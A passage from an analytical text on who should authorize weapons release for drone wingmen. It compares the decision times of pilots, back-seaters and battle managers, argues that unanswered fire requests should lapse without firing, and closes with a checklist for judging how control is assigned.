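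A pilot who spends 40 percent of their attention on flying has 60 percent left for decisions, so a 25-second decision takes almost 42 seconds. A back-seater can concentrate on the request but needs 5 extra seconds per decision to confer with the pilot. A battle manager loses 10 seconds per decision because messages pass through a relay.

| Controller | Seconds per decision | Third decision complete | Within 100 seconds? |
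|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pilot, 40% of attention on flying | 41.7 | 125 | No |
| Pilot, 20% of attention on flying | 31.3 | 94 | Yes |
| Back-seater | 30 | 90 | Yes |
| One battle manager | 35 | 105 | No |
| Two battle managers | 35 | 70 | Yes |

The two battle managers finish first because they work in parallel, with one handling two requests and the other handling one. The back-seater finishes next, but small changes to the assumptions would alter the order.

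The pilot's result depends mainly on how demanding the flying is. If flying takes 25 percent of the pilot's attention, the pilot completes the third decision at exactly 100 seconds. The pilot could be faster on a quiet patrol and much slower in a close fight. The number of drones also matters. Even the pilot who spends 40 percent of their attention on flying can answer two requests in 83 seconds.

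The lone battle manager misses the deadline by only 5 seconds, and that assumes the manager waits for each message to get through before looking at the next request. If the manager can start on the second request while the first answer is still on its way, the delays overlap and the third decision is complete at 85 seconds, sooner than the back-seater's. Whether the software allows this overlap could matter more than how far away the manager is.

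The back-seater's time assumes that the fighter flies fairly smoothly. If the aircraft has to make hard turns for 15 seconds and nobody aboard can look at a request during that time, the back-seater finishes at 105 seconds and the pilot with easy flying at 109. The battle managers lose no time unless they are under attack too.

Doubtful contacts take longer. If each needs 35 seconds of attention instead of 25, only the two battle managers meet the deadline, at 90 seconds. The busy pilot could just meet it by cutting each decision to 20 seconds, but the 5 seconds saved might be the time needed to compare the label with a second source. The log would record only that the pilot had answered everything on time.

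The options can also be combined. Suppose the busy pilot keeps one wingman and hands the other two to a battle manager as soon as the requests arrive, and the handover occupies both people for 20 seconds. The pilot finishes the remaining decision at 62 seconds, and the manager finishes the last one at 90. If the pilot deals with one request before starting the handover, the manager finishes at 132 seconds, later than the pilot would have finished alone. A commander who expects several requests at once should therefore divide control of the wingmen before the fight.

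Whoever the controller is, a request to fire must expire if it is not answered in time, and the wingman must hold fire. The busy pilot starts the third decision after 83 seconds and finishes it at 125. If neither had turned, the wingman and its target would by then have flown a combined 75 kilometers since the request, so the approval would be badly out of date. If the wingman still has a shot, it can send a new request with current data.

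Under the opposite rule, which treats silence as approval, the wingman would fire automatically in the cases that a human had examined least or doubted most, because the requests that run out of time are those at the end of the queue and those that made the controller hesitate. Letting requests lapse means missing some shots, but commanders can miss fewer by adding controllers, assigning fewer drones to each, or setting narrow release parameters while there is still time to think about them.

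### A checklist for judging an assignment

Anyone who has to approve or criticize an assignment of control can ask the following questions. A good answer names people or positions and gives times.

1. Who holds each power in each phase of the mission, from launch to recovery, and who in particular may authorize weapons?
2. What else does that person have to do when the requests arrive, and who can take over that work?
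3. How many requests could arrive together, and did the controller answer that many before the deadline in a realistic exercise that included false contacts?
4. Can the controller see where an identification came from, how old it is and whether another source disagrees?
5. How many links must a cancellation pass through, and what does the wingman do if one of them fails?
6. Does every unanswered request lapse without firing, and does every permission expire by itself?
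7. After a handover, does the wingman reject weapon commands from its previous controller and delete that person's permissions?
8. Who takes over if the controller is lost, and has the unit practiced this without warning?
9. Will the log show who authorized a shot, what that person saw and how long they had to decide?
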